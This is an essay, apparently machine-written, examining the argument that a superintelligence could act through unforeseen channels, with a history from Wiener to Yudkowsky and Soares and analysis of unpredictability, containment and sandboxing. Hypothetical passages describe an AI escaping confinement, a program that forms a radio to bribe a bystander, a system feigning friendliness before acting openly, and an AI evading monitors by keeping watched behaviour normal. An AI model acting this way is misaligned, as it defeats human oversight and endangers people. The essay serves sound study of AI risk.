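# The argument that a self-improving superintelligence could act through means no one foresaw

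## What the argument says and where it came from

Some people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) argue, as part of their case, that a machine much smarter than any person could affect the world by means nobody had foreseen or guarded against. It might get messages out of a computer its makers believed was sealed, or get people to act for it in ways no engineer had listed as a risk. If the machine could also improve itself, it might do these things before anyone noticed that it had become able to. The argument matters in practice because one natural way to keep a dangerous machine in check is to list everything it could do and block each item, and such a list would omit any action nobody foresaw.

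*Superintelligence* here means a hypothetical system that fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who put the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mean something stronger, a system "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book). The difference matters because a good list of precautions is the work of many people over many years, and a machine that can outthink each of them may still not outthink all of them together.

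*Self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system redesigns itself to be more capable, or designs a more capable successor, and the improved system then does the same again. A *channel* is any physical or social route by which a system can receive information or have an effect outside itself. A network cable is a channel, and so is a technician who reads the screen and might act on what is written there. An agent's *option set* contains all the actions open to it in a situation, whether or not an observer has thought of them. The argument depends on this inclusion of unforeseen actions, because an engineer who cuts the cable removes some options but can be wrong about which ones remain.

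### The five premises

Writers who hold this view rarely lay it out step by step, but it comes to something like this:

1. A system far more capable than people could exist, and could raise its own capability.
2. People could not predict its particular actions.
3. Its option set would include effective means, among them new channels, that people had not thought of.
4. It could find and use those means before people noticed.
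5. Its goals would conflict with ours.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. Premise 2 requires only that an observer can't predict which action a system will take, which could be true even if the observer knew every action open to it. Premise 3 adds that the observer doesn't know all of the system's possible actions.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Suppose that engineers list every route to harm they can think of and block them all. Call this list K, and call the system's option set O. The system still has the options in O that are outside K, and by premise 3 some of those are effective. By premise 2, the engineers cannot claim to know that the system will leave those options alone. The case matters because, by premise 1, such a system could exist. So listing and blocking the known routes does not prove the system safe. This is the *modest conclusion*, and it needs only premises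 1 to 3.

The argument needs only a weaker version of premise 3. A proof of safety fails if it does not rule out effective options outside K, so nobody has to show that one exists. A prison governor who has bricked up every known tunnel has not shown that escape is impossible, even if it is.

The modest conclusion also holds whether the system is friendly or hostile. Even if it is true, engineers might establish safety in some other way, for instance by knowing the system's goals. Blocking the known routes would still be useful if it removed nearly all of the danger, which it might.

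The *strong conclusion*, that catastrophe is likely, requires a good deal more. It needs premise 4 because people who notice in time may be able to intervene, and premise 5 because a system with no reason to act against people may never use the unforeseen means. It also needs "could exist" in premise 1 to become "will exist", and a stronger premise 3, on which the unforeseen means probably exist and are good enough to succeed even if people fight back. The conclusion then depends on how likely each premise is. If, for illustration, each premise has a probability of 0.9 given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. At 0.8 each it is about 0.33, and at 0.7 about 0.17. So a person can find every premise plausible without being committed to thinking catastrophe likely. These figures are not an upper limit on the danger from AI, since a system might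 also do harm by familiar means.

### From Wiener to Vinge

Several parts of the argument already appear in the work of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited a checkers program that learned. Such programs scored each possible move by weighing factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility. A learning program also periodically reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weights to fit those that had ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, the checkers program played markedly better than its programmer, with tactics that Wiener said "may be quite unforeseen".

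This is good evidence for premise 2 but no evidence for premise 3. The programmer supplied the factors, and the rules of checkers fix the legal moves, so the programmer could in principle have written down every option.

Wiener also came close to premise 4, without assuming that machines would become smarter than people. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but he worried that they might do so only after it had caused damage. To stop a machine in time, people need both the power to stop it and the information that they should. He compared an operator who lacks that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns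 that he should have halted production six months earlier.

The bottle factory also has the wrong goal, which is Wiener's version of premise 5. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games and won on points at the cost of national survival. He did not assert premise 1. He thought that the brain would, for a long time, remain better at some level of reasoning, though that level might keep moving upwards.

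The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the missing premise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". The inference that it could design better machines is sound, but the definition does not establish how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to make. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most later writing on the subject is about that condition. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would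 build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked Good's intelligence explosion to people's inability to foresee what would follow it. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said that fellow novelists who wrote specific stories about what technology might do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because any story set after the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence had to describe the actions of minds the writer could not understand. He called this arrival the Singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

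Vinge also argued against locking such a mind up. He imagined a person shut in their own house, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner. Over years of their own time, Vinge held, the prisoner would surely come up with a way to escape. He doesn't say what it would be. The reader has to grant that with so much time there would be one, which is close to premise 3. The example makes this easier to grant than it should be, because time to think helps only if the house has an exit, and the data link already provides one. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Vinge was answering, expected that people could confine such devices and still examine and use their results safely.

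Vinge himself thought speed was the less important difference. He called a mind that merely thinks faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from ours in kind, though he admitted it was hard to say how. The distinction matters for premise 3. A confined mind that is only weakly superhuman finds what people would have found with more time, so a large enough team of human inspectors could hope to find it first. More inspectors might not help if the mind is strongly superhuman.

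### From Yudkowsky to the 2025 book

Burden and his co-authors recall that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe". They call such scepticism reasonable because the claims did not yet have a formal framework or observations to support them.

Yudkowsky set out to provide the framework. According to Burden et al., he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Even then, his default scenario was that the first self-modifying AI to surpass the human level would hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He seems to have believed at the time that people could control such a system if they made it friendly. The institute later shifted its focus from building advanced AI to its dangers, and in 2012 it took the name Machine Intelligence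 Research Institute (MIRI).

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out its reasoning. Bostrom bases his case for disaster on the claims that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals and that systems with almost any final goal would want to acquire resources. He uses these two claims to support premise 5. According to the outline, he brings in unforeseen means when he discusses remedies. Restricting what a superintelligence can do is unreliable because it is likely to see ways of manipulating the world "which we don't", so the only control method that might work is to shape what it wants. This applies the modest conclusion as advice to engineers, and the advice does not depend on Bostrom's being right that disaster is the default.

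Bostrom also describes how the disaster might go. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book's sixth chapter, gives the order of events. Researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, the system becomes the main force behind its own improvement, it prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and it then acts openly. The summary also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing people to a person facing a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. He argued that the growth in brain size before humans had brought no spectacular gain in physical power. If Davis is right, the demanding form of premise 3 is doubtful, because a very intelligent system might have many unforeseen options but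 none that would let it prevail. The modest conclusion survives, because Davis gives a reason to doubt that intelligence guarantees power but no way to show that a given system lacks it.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has focused most directly on unpredictability. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof of what MIRI's circle calls Vinge's principle, that a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict every decision of a more intelligent one. He concluded that people can make AI safer but never fully safe. The claim that AI can never be fully safe goes too far, because a system could be perfectly safe even if nobody could predict its next move. Unpredictability only removes one way of showing that it is safe. Yampolskiy also notes that Bostrom, commenting on Vinge's essay, was "not at all sure" that the future beyond the Singularity would be unpredictable,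 since anyone who knew the values of the minds in charge could say a good deal about the world they would make.

Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, now make the most confident version of the argument. Kraus reports that they expect someone to build superintelligence because companies are trying to, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics forbids it. Such a system could use science and technology that people do not yet understand, and it would have the advantage of speed, since computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire. People facing it would be like a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Its goals would probably be alien to ours, because engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour looks right instead of designing it part by part, and good behaviour in training may come from strange motives.

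*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not claim to predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the book's distinction between "hard calls", such as which strategy the machine would use or which technologies it would invent, and "easy calls", such as who would prevail. In the same way, one can predict that a strong chess program will win without foreseeing its moves. The book concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat that MIRI posted in February 2025, makes MIRI's case more briefly. It starts from the leading AI companies' stated aim of building systems that can do anything a human can.

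Critics of the book dispute different premises. Kraus thinks it is still an open question how hard it is to give a superintelligence acceptable goals, whether a hostile one would succeed, and what the world will have done by the time one exists. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* says that many people in the AI industry accept that superintelligent AI will come and will be powerful, but dispute premise 5. The article argues that the weakest part of the case is the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone, and that people would find it much easier to stay in control than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

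## Why a smarter agent's moves are hard to predict and its results easier

Premise 2 is that people could not predict the particular actions of a system far more capable than they are. Its defenders think people can still often predict what a smarter agent will achieve without being able to predict how, and they usually explain this with chess.

If Anna, a club player, could predict every move of a strong chess engine, she could play as well as the engine by choosing the move she predicted it would make in her position. She does not play that well, so she cannot predict every move. *Vingean unpredictability*, named after Vernor Vinge, is the inability to predict an agent's exact actions because it is smarter than the predictor, even when the predictor knows its goal and can tell that it will probably succeed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about giving AI systems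 acceptable goals, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to the University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. In building a superhuman player, Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to intuit its moves in advance, but they still knew that it would try to win.

Suppose Anna guesses well enough to have a 50% chance of naming each of the engine's 40 moves. Her chance of naming all 40 is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion, yet her prediction that the engine will win is almost certain to be right. Even with a 90% chance on each move, she would name the whole game only about 1.5% of the time. For an even chance of naming them all, she would need a chance of more than 98% on each move.

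Long sequences of choices are hard to predict whoever makes them, so the engine's being smarter explains only part of Anna's difficulty. She would also fail to predict a whole game by a clubmate of her own strength, who may choose differently among several good moves, or by a beginner, whose blunders follow no plan. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a program can be unpredictable despite being worse than people overall, if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. The engine presents a further difficulty because, by the copying argument, Anna cannot learn to predict its moves through study unless she also becomes as good as the engine.

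### Knowing the result without the route

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player can't predict either man's moves. She can only guess the move that looks best to her, so she makes the same guess for both. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change these guesses, but it does change her prediction of the final position, which she expects to be one of the many in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss for Kasparov would be evidence against her belief, so the belief is testable, although some critics deny that the same is true of forecasts about superintelligence.

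The result is easier to predict than the moves partly because "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of different games, while a prediction of every move covers only one. "Mr. G wins" also covers a vast number, so the explanation also depends on how Kasparov plays. He chooses his moves to reach a game he wins and avoid one that Mr. G wins. If Mr. G blocks one way of winning, Kasparov looks for another, so the result depends much less than the moves do on what happens during the game.

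Yudkowsky also gave an example without an opponent. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had set out from somewhere else. The usual kind of shortcut in prediction also gives the intermediate steps. For example, if a coin shows heads and someone turns it over once a minute, anyone can work out that it will show heads after 100 minutes and tails after 37. The visitor can predict only the destination, and to do so he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

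In chess, we know a player's goal from the rules. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, object that nobody will know an advanced AI system's goal in this way. They imagine a robot that engineers have trained to find a red square in a maze. Once released and given access to red paint, it paints the ground red, because it had learned to value red ground. Its behaviour in the maze fit both goals. They add that if a system's "goal" is only a summary of how it tends to behave, predicting the behaviour from the goal is circular.

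The charge of circularity goes too far, because past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour. Arbital recommends that if a short description fits the consequences of an agent's past actions, we treat it as a possible goal and expect similar consequences. But as the robot shows, this inference fails when new surroundings offer options that the old ones lacked. Premise 3 is about such options, so predicting results from an observed goal is least reliable in the circumstances that the larger argument describes.

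A weaker claim avoids the difficulty. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims only that smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". Nobody has to know the destination to make this claim, but without knowing it, they can't tell whether to worry. The claim also assumes that the destination is within reach. Kasparov, for example, could lose to Anna if he started the game with only his king and pawns.

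### Why this is not randomness

For Yudkowsky, an intelligent agent is unpredictable in a different way from a lottery. In a 2008 sentence that Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph, he contrasted the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence with the "noisy unpredictability" of a random number generator.

One objection is that randomness can also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable result. A comment in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, gives the example of a fair coin, which is not intelligent. We can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads, even though we can't predict any single toss. The reply is that the prediction about the total follows from the predictions about the tosses. If each toss has a 50% chance of heads, the chance of between 450 and 550 heads in 1,000 tosses is over 99.8%. Anna's prediction that she will lose does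 not follow in this way from her predictions of the engine's moves.

Arbital demonstrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, Anna writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If she has no idea which of 20 legal moves it will make, she can give each one 5%. RandomBlue then picks a move at random, using her probabilities. On every turn, she assigns the same probabilities to RandomBlue's next move as to Deep Blue's, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

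Suppose Anna thinks there is a 1% chance that Deep Blue will make a move that lets her take its queen, mostly because the sacrifice might work for some reason she has not seen. Deep Blue makes the move only if its search rates it above every alternative, while RandomBlue makes it one time in a hundred whether it works or not. So if Deep Blue offers its queen, Anna should expect to lose sooner than she had thought, but if RandomBlue does, she should probably take it. The two opponents' moves surprise her equally, but she can learn something about the position only from Deep Blue's.

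Anna knows all the rules of chess, and everything about the position follows from them, but unlike a perfect reasoner she can't work out all the consequences. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a surprising move by Stockfish 17, a current chess engine, as evidence of a fact about those consequences that the opponent did not know. The surprise is limited, because the engine makes only legal moves and Anna could have listed every move open to it. Chess therefore supports premise 2 but not premise 3.

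### Approving a design without knowing what it will do

Vinge's principle is that the less intelligent cannot predict every decision of the more intelligent. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, this means that in domains too complicated for perfect play, anyone who builds an agent smarter than herself must approve its design without knowing exactly what it will perceive, what state it will be in or what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers did not know exactly which moves it would make, but they could study how it searched through possible continuations and conclude that it was searching for wins, which gave them good reason to expect it to play well.

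People who study agents that build other agents turn this into a rule about how the designer may reason about the successor. The designer may not rely on a specific prediction, such as "in this situation it will do A", but may rely on a general statement, such as "it will take an action only if it has good reason to think that the action serves the goal". A self-improving system would have to follow the same rule when deciding whether to approve a smarter successor it had designed, and if it wanted the successor to keep its goals, it would face the same problem as human engineers.

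People can still be confident in a system whose outputs they can't predict. A programmer who writes a routine for multiplying large numbers does not know the product of two particular 50-digit numbers, but may be able to prove that the routine always gives the right answer. Vinge's principle doesn't settle whether anyone could prove something comparable about a superintelligence.

Arbital also qualifies the principle by saying that the designer gives up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". A reader commenting on the page asks why a person could not predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations on paper. In principle a person could, but not in time for the game. If a program needs a billion operations to choose a move, a person who performs one a second will take about 32 years to reproduce the choice. So, at least for programs like Deep Blue,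 the principle rules out only prediction in the time and with the effort that people have available.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy tried to turn the chess argument into a proof about superintelligence in general. What he set out to prove is that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

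1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. Then the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

The weak point is the step from 2 to 3. A chess player who secretly consults an engine can make all the engine's decisions, but nobody thinks this makes him as good at chess as the engine. Ruling out this example means requiring the person to reach the decisions by unaided thought. That makes the step plausible, but it also limits the conclusion to unaided thought. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concede much of this in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such results. They list the theorem as proved but not rigorous, query the definition of "superhuman", and say that the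 proof depends on an unstated definition.

Even without this difficulty, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it means only that a person will fail to predict at least one decision. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, he could predict 999 of them without contradicting the proof, and the one he misses may not matter. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the proof does not exclude imperfect predictions that are good enough, and ask how much predictability is sufficient. That question is more useful for safety, because an engineer who could reliably tell whether a system was about to hurt anyone would not need to predict how it would phrase its next sentence.

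The proof also leaves engineers several ways to manage without unaided prediction, such as running a copy of the system. If the system is a program that always does the same thing with the same input, a copy given that input will show what the original will do. Running the copy takes as much computing as running the original, and the engineers must know the input in advance, which is hard when it comes from the outside world. The copy may also be as dangerous as the original if it can affect the people watching it.

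People could instead make the system propose each action and wait for approval. They can often check an answer that they could not have found. For example, it is easier to confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633 than to find those two factors given only the product. An inspector can therefore judge a proposal without having predicted it, but must recognise when one is harmful. If a plan relies on facts people do not know, the inspector could miss the harm.

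Or engineers could limit what the system can do. Yampolskiy (2020) himself says in *On Controllability of AI* that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code and is fully controllable and safe. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements. A superintelligence restricted to making marks on that board could not do better than perfect play, which people already know. They might still be unable to predict which of two equally good squares it would choose, but either choice is harmless. If engineers know the whole option set O and every option in it is safe, premise 2 can be true without creating any danger. Premise 3 concerns whether they could know the whole of O for a system that can affect the world.

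### What Rice's theorem adds

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem generalises Alan Turing's result that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

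For any program P, we can build a system that runs P and then harms someone if P ever stops. This system is safe if and only if P never stops. A checker that could correctly classify every such system could therefore tell us which programs stop, which Turing proved impossible. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use this area of mathematics to argue against strict containment. They assume that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal computer can run, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. To contain it strictly, people would have to simulate all this, which they cannot do.

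Unlike Yampolskiy's proof, Rice's theorem applies to a person with any amount of computing power. It rules out a universal safety test that is never wrong and always gives an answer, but it does not show that any particular AI system is unpredictable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator either, yet people make reliable calculators. They do so by writing programs they can understand. An inspector could likewise reject every system he could not prove safe. He would reject some safe systems, but the theorem does not imply that he would approve a dangerous one.

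Rice's theorem also has nothing to do with intelligence. The system built from P might be a few lines long and quite stupid, so the theorem cannot support the claim that machines become harder to predict as they become smarter.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think some of the worry survives their own example. They say the people who want to run a system must show that it is safe, and that a highly intelligent system, unlike a simple calculator, could probably simulate any program. This ability alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. An ordinary office computer has it, apart from limits of memory, and its owner stays in control by choosing what to run. But an owner has less control over an agent that chooses for itself which programs to run, so the reply has some force for such agents.

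They also argue, for each highly intelligent system separately, that it cannot know for certain how it will decide a question before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system's decisions would be safe, the system could apply it to itself and know in advance. They conclude that no such procedure exists. The argument covers only procedures simpler than the system, so it does not rule out running a full copy, and they admit that they have no proof of their starting claim. They also accept that the argument does not rule out predictions of probability, since a person can be fairly sure that he will not have ice cream for dinner without thinking it over.

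Their remaining objection to relying on probability is based on the good regulator theorem, by which a controller must contain a model of the thing it controls. They say that if the model has to be as complex as the AI system, it may be just as dangerous. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem is about the best possible controllers, and a controller can be good enough without being the best.

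### What remains predictable

Several participants in the early debate thought that much would be predictable even in Vinge's Singularity. Bostrom, one of two whom Yampolskiy reports at length, expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought economic reasoning would predict some of their behavior. To turn his point about the values of those in charge into a forecast, he suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives, then working out which state of the world would best satisfy each one. He thought the future would probably settle into one of those states.

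The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He said predictions might become much less reliable, but people could at least rule out some possibilities, for instance with the laws of physics.

These are good replies to the claim that people could know nothing, but weaker replies to premise 2. Bostrom's forecasts are about results, and the chess example already allows for predicting those. His forecasts also depend on the superintelligence having inherited the values people meant it to have, which contradicts premise 5. A prediction can also be correct without being reassuring, as with Anna's best prediction, which is that she will lose.

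Finney (1998), in a mailing-list discussion of Vinge's ideas, compared people facing a superintelligence to ants facing people, and held that ants can predict some of what we do. An ant may learn where people drop crumbs without learning anything about pesticide. The comparison supports the view that some of a superintelligence's behaviour would be predictable, but it gives no reason to think we could predict the part we needed to.

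In his reply to critics, Vinge said it was still very credible that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively "less knowable" than in the past, which was the mild form of his claim. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that a mind with human powers of understanding could grasp higher minds at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition was still that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he said he had come to find a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

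The most exact support for general predictions comes from work on systems much simpler than minds. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step. His examples include cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change at once, each following a fixed rule based on its own state and its neighbours' states. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such automata are still unpredictable when only an approximate description is needed. They replaced blocks of cells with single cells and looked for a new rule for the shorter row.

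According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule and simplifying at the end. In one easy example, which is not irreducible, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Suppose the cells are grouped in pairs, and a pair counts as black if both its cells are. After two steps, a pair is black only if it and both neighbouring pairs were black at the start. The pairs therefore obey the same rule as the cells, and one can follow them with half as many cells and half as many steps.

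Israeli and Goldenfeld found that automata whose details are irreducible can be predictable, and even reducible, at a coarser level. Rule 110, a standard example of irreducibility, became much simpler at that level. *Prediction* (2010) gives an everyday parallel. Each cubic metre of air in an office contains more than 10^25 molecules, and nobody can predict the path of any of them after a few collisions, yet people can easily predict the air pressure.

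This disproves the inference from "nobody can predict the details" to "nobody can predict anything", but it does not guarantee that the questions people most want to ask about an AI system have answers at the coarser level. A description that averages over a system's actions may leave out the one message that causes harm. This hardly matters with air, because molecules have no goals and the chance that they will happen to move together in a harmful way is too small to worry about. An intelligent agent chooses its actions for their effects, so it may do something that would almost never happen by chance. If it knew which features of its behaviour people were monitoring, it could keep those normal and act through the details they had averaged away.

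## Means that nobody has thought of

Anna can list every move open to the chess engine, even if she can't predict which one it will choose. Premise 3 is about options that are not on the observer's list.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, thinks a superintelligence would probably have options that people "could not have dreamed of". Nobody can give a direct example, because describing such an option requires having thought of it. Conitzer instead imagines ants that have somehow got people to serve them, by making people feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. The people breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer contrasts this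 with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which people can anticipate.

The story makes premise 3 clearer but does not support it. Ants lack almost all our concepts, and a critic can deny that a superintelligence would be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

### Holding an agent's strategies in mind

Yudkowsky proposed the term *cognitive uncontainability* in 2015. According to Arbital, an agent is cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. The term refers to the limits of the observer's mind, so an agent in a locked room may still be uncontainable.

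A perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable, since people can play perfectly too. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board. He can list its 20 possible first moves, but there are 197,281 possible sequences of play by the time each side has moved twice. The program is still containable off the board, since the novice knows it won't knock the pieces over.

The chess example is broader than premise 3 needs, because the novice can't survey all the sequences of moves but could generate any of them with enough time. The term "cognitive uncontainability" therefore covers both cases where there are too many options to survey and cases where a person would not know how to list some of them. Yampolskiy blurs the distinction further by defining the term as an inability to predict which specific actions a system will take, which is all that premise 2 claims.

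*Strong cognitive uncontainability* is closer to what the argument about new channels requires. Here the agent can win by using facts the observer doesn't know, so the observer would not recognise that the plan was good even if he saw it. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century family that wants to cool its home. The family could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would give them no reason to expect cooler rooms. The machine compresses a vapour, which makes it hot enough to give off heat outside, and then lets it expand, which makes it cold enough to absorb heat from the room. *Strong uncontainability*, a companion page that sets the example in the 10th century, points out that an observer would first have to learn how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can power a compressor.

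If the plan required a medieval inspector's approval, he would have no grounds for giving or refusing it. But he could learn the missing facts, and someone could show him the machine working, whereas Conitzer's ants could never learn what a farm is. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether people dealing with a superintelligence would be more like the inspector or the ants. If they lacked only facts, an inspector could demand an explanation and test it before approving anything.

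### How a small game becomes a rich domain

Tic-tac-toe is safe only if nothing outside the game can affect it. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes a game treated purely as a set of rules from the same game played in the world. In "logical" chess, the universe consists of a board and two players, and the rules are its laws of physics. In real chess, a player can also bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the pieces when nobody is looking.

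*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to us, if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search out all the best strategies, and if what we know of its workings does not let us easily rule out a given event. Logical chess meets the first condition for most people but not the second, because its rules guarantee, for example, that a bishop stays on squares of the colour it started on. *Rich domain* ranks tic-tac-toe in the real world as richer than logical Go, although Go has more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms.

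The ranking makes sense once we count the computer as a physical object that draws current, gives off heat and radio noise, and shows marks to a person. A program running on it can therefore do more than make moves in a game. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that switches its transistors to form a radio, reaches the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent. An evolutionary algorithm once produced a circuit that worked as a radio, though no one had planned it, so the example is less far-fetched than it sounds.

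Yudkowsky also argues that everything in the universe constantly interacts, so that even a pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational influence on the Moon. But an influence is useful as a channel only if the sender can vary it and something at the other end responds to the variation. The pull of a ten-gram pebble would move the Moon by roughly the width of an atomic nucleus in a year, and throwing the pebble ten metres changes that pull by less than one part in ten million. A computer has many ways to affect the real world mainly because the world contains receivers, networks and people, all of which can respond strongly to weak signals.

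Engineers can remove many of these means. *Strong uncontainability* considers an "Oracle", a system that only answers questions, inside a computational sandbox, a restricted environment for running a program. Its makers might be able to limit its outputs so much that it could not exploit human psychology and would have too few physical effects to do anything interesting. The page leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a sandbox, without rich output channels, is more like 20% or 80%.

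### Three grades of unforeseen means

People who disagree about unforeseen means often have different things in mind, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

The first grade of unforeseen means is an overlooked case of a known kind. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Leonhard Euler supposed that at least five smaller fifth powers are always needed to add up to a fifth power. In 1966, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin used a computer to find that 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5. Euler knew all the arithmetic needed to check this, but he had never come across those numbers.

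The second grade is a new use of known physics or psychology. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed powered flight in a 1962 chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). When the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that people could not fly, the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. The necessary laws of nature were known, but Newcomb did not see, or would not accept, what others could do with them.

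A method belongs to the third grade if it relies on facts that people do not yet know. Clarke's examples include X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895 and doctors soon used to look at broken bones. In 1890, a person who wanted to hide the contents of a closed wooden box could have listed and blocked every known way of looking inside, but the list would have omitted X-rays. The grade depends on what the observer knows, so the air conditioner belongs in the third grade for people in the 11th century but not for us.

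The claim that a superintelligence would have unforeseen means becomes less plausible as the grade rises. The first grade requires only an overlooked case of a familiar kind, which is likely when the list of cases is long. If there are 1,000 dangerous routes of familiar kinds, and a team has an independent 99.9% chance of spotting each, the chance that it spots them all is only about 37%. The second grade requires that some known fact has a powerful use that nobody has noticed. This has happened often enough that it will probably happen again, though a particular machine might not be in a position to exploit that use. The third grade requires an undiscovered fact with a practical use, and a machine that can both learn the fact and exploit it with the equipment it has.

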